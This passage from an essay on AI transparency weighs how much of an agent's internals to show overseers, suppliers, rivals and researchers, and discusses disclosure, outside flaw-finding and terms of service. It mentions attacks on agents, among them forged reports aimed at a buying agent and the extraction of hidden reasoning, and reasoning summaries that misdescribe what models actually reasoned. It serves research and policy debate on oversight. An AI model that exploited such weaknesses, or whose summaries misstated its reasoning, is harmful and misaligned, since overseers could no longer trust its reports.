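It makes sense to show an overseer more of an agent's internals than anyone else, because an overseer needs to know the agent's actual reasons and can't learn enough about them from its behaviour. A supplier needs one number, such as the highest price the agent will pay. A thief needs a login, and a rival developer needs a large amount of good reasoning, even if it isn't the reasoning the agent actually used. The supplier and the rival can get much of what they want from the agent's behaviour, even when its internals are hidden.

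Hall and colleagues might agree, since they write that their principles don't require anyone to publish every detail of a system. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer first and the public only after there has been time for a fix. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to show people whom neither the owner nor the developer has chosen, such as academics, journalists and customers.

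Some information helps both overseers and attackers. To notice that the buying agent counted a copied report twice, an overseer has to know how much each report changes the agent's beliefs. A supplier needs the same figure to decide how many reports to forge. Because the owner can't divide the file into a safe part and a dangerous part, the owner has to decide which people to trust with all of it.

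### Whether open inspection finds flaws

The case for letting outsiders examine a system rests largely on Linus's Law, which holds that if enough people look, someone will find each flaw. Many software companies now pay outsiders who report flaws. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that openness improves security only if people study the code and the developers fix what they find.

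Outsiders have found serious flaws in AI agents, often without seeing how the systems worked. Quarkslab's testers, Panfilov and colleagues, and Xint all worked through the normal interface. The developers fixed the flaws in their encrypted blocks after outsiders reported them. These researchers needed permission to test and someone willing to act on the results. Publishing the design might have sped up their work.

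Open models made other discoveries possible. Lu and colleagues had to record a model's hidden reasoning to check whether the elicited reasoning was genuine. *Leaky Thoughts* found personal data in reasoning traces because the models it studied displayed them. Panfilov and colleagues had to break the protection on commercial models to discover that some summaries misdescribed the models' reasoning. Hall and colleagues argue from the history of computer security and don't measure whether people find flaws faster in open AI systems than in closed ones.

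Finding a flaw in a model is also less useful than finding one in ordinary software, because model flaws are often harder to fix. OpenAI could change how its servers handled reasoning blocks, but knowing that a tiny change to an image makes LeWorldModel misplace a block doesn't tell anyone which of its weights to change. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that, for this reason, AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security. If nobody can fix a flaw, publishing it may help attackers more than defenders. Even when a developer improves an open-weight model, people can keep using the old copies.

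These problems are a reason to be careful about publishing some flaws, but they don't justify preventing people from looking for flaws. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage security research, and that some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings. Lu and colleagues didn't test their method on commercial models, partly because the providers' terms restrict that kind of extraction, but the July distillers extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models despite such terms.
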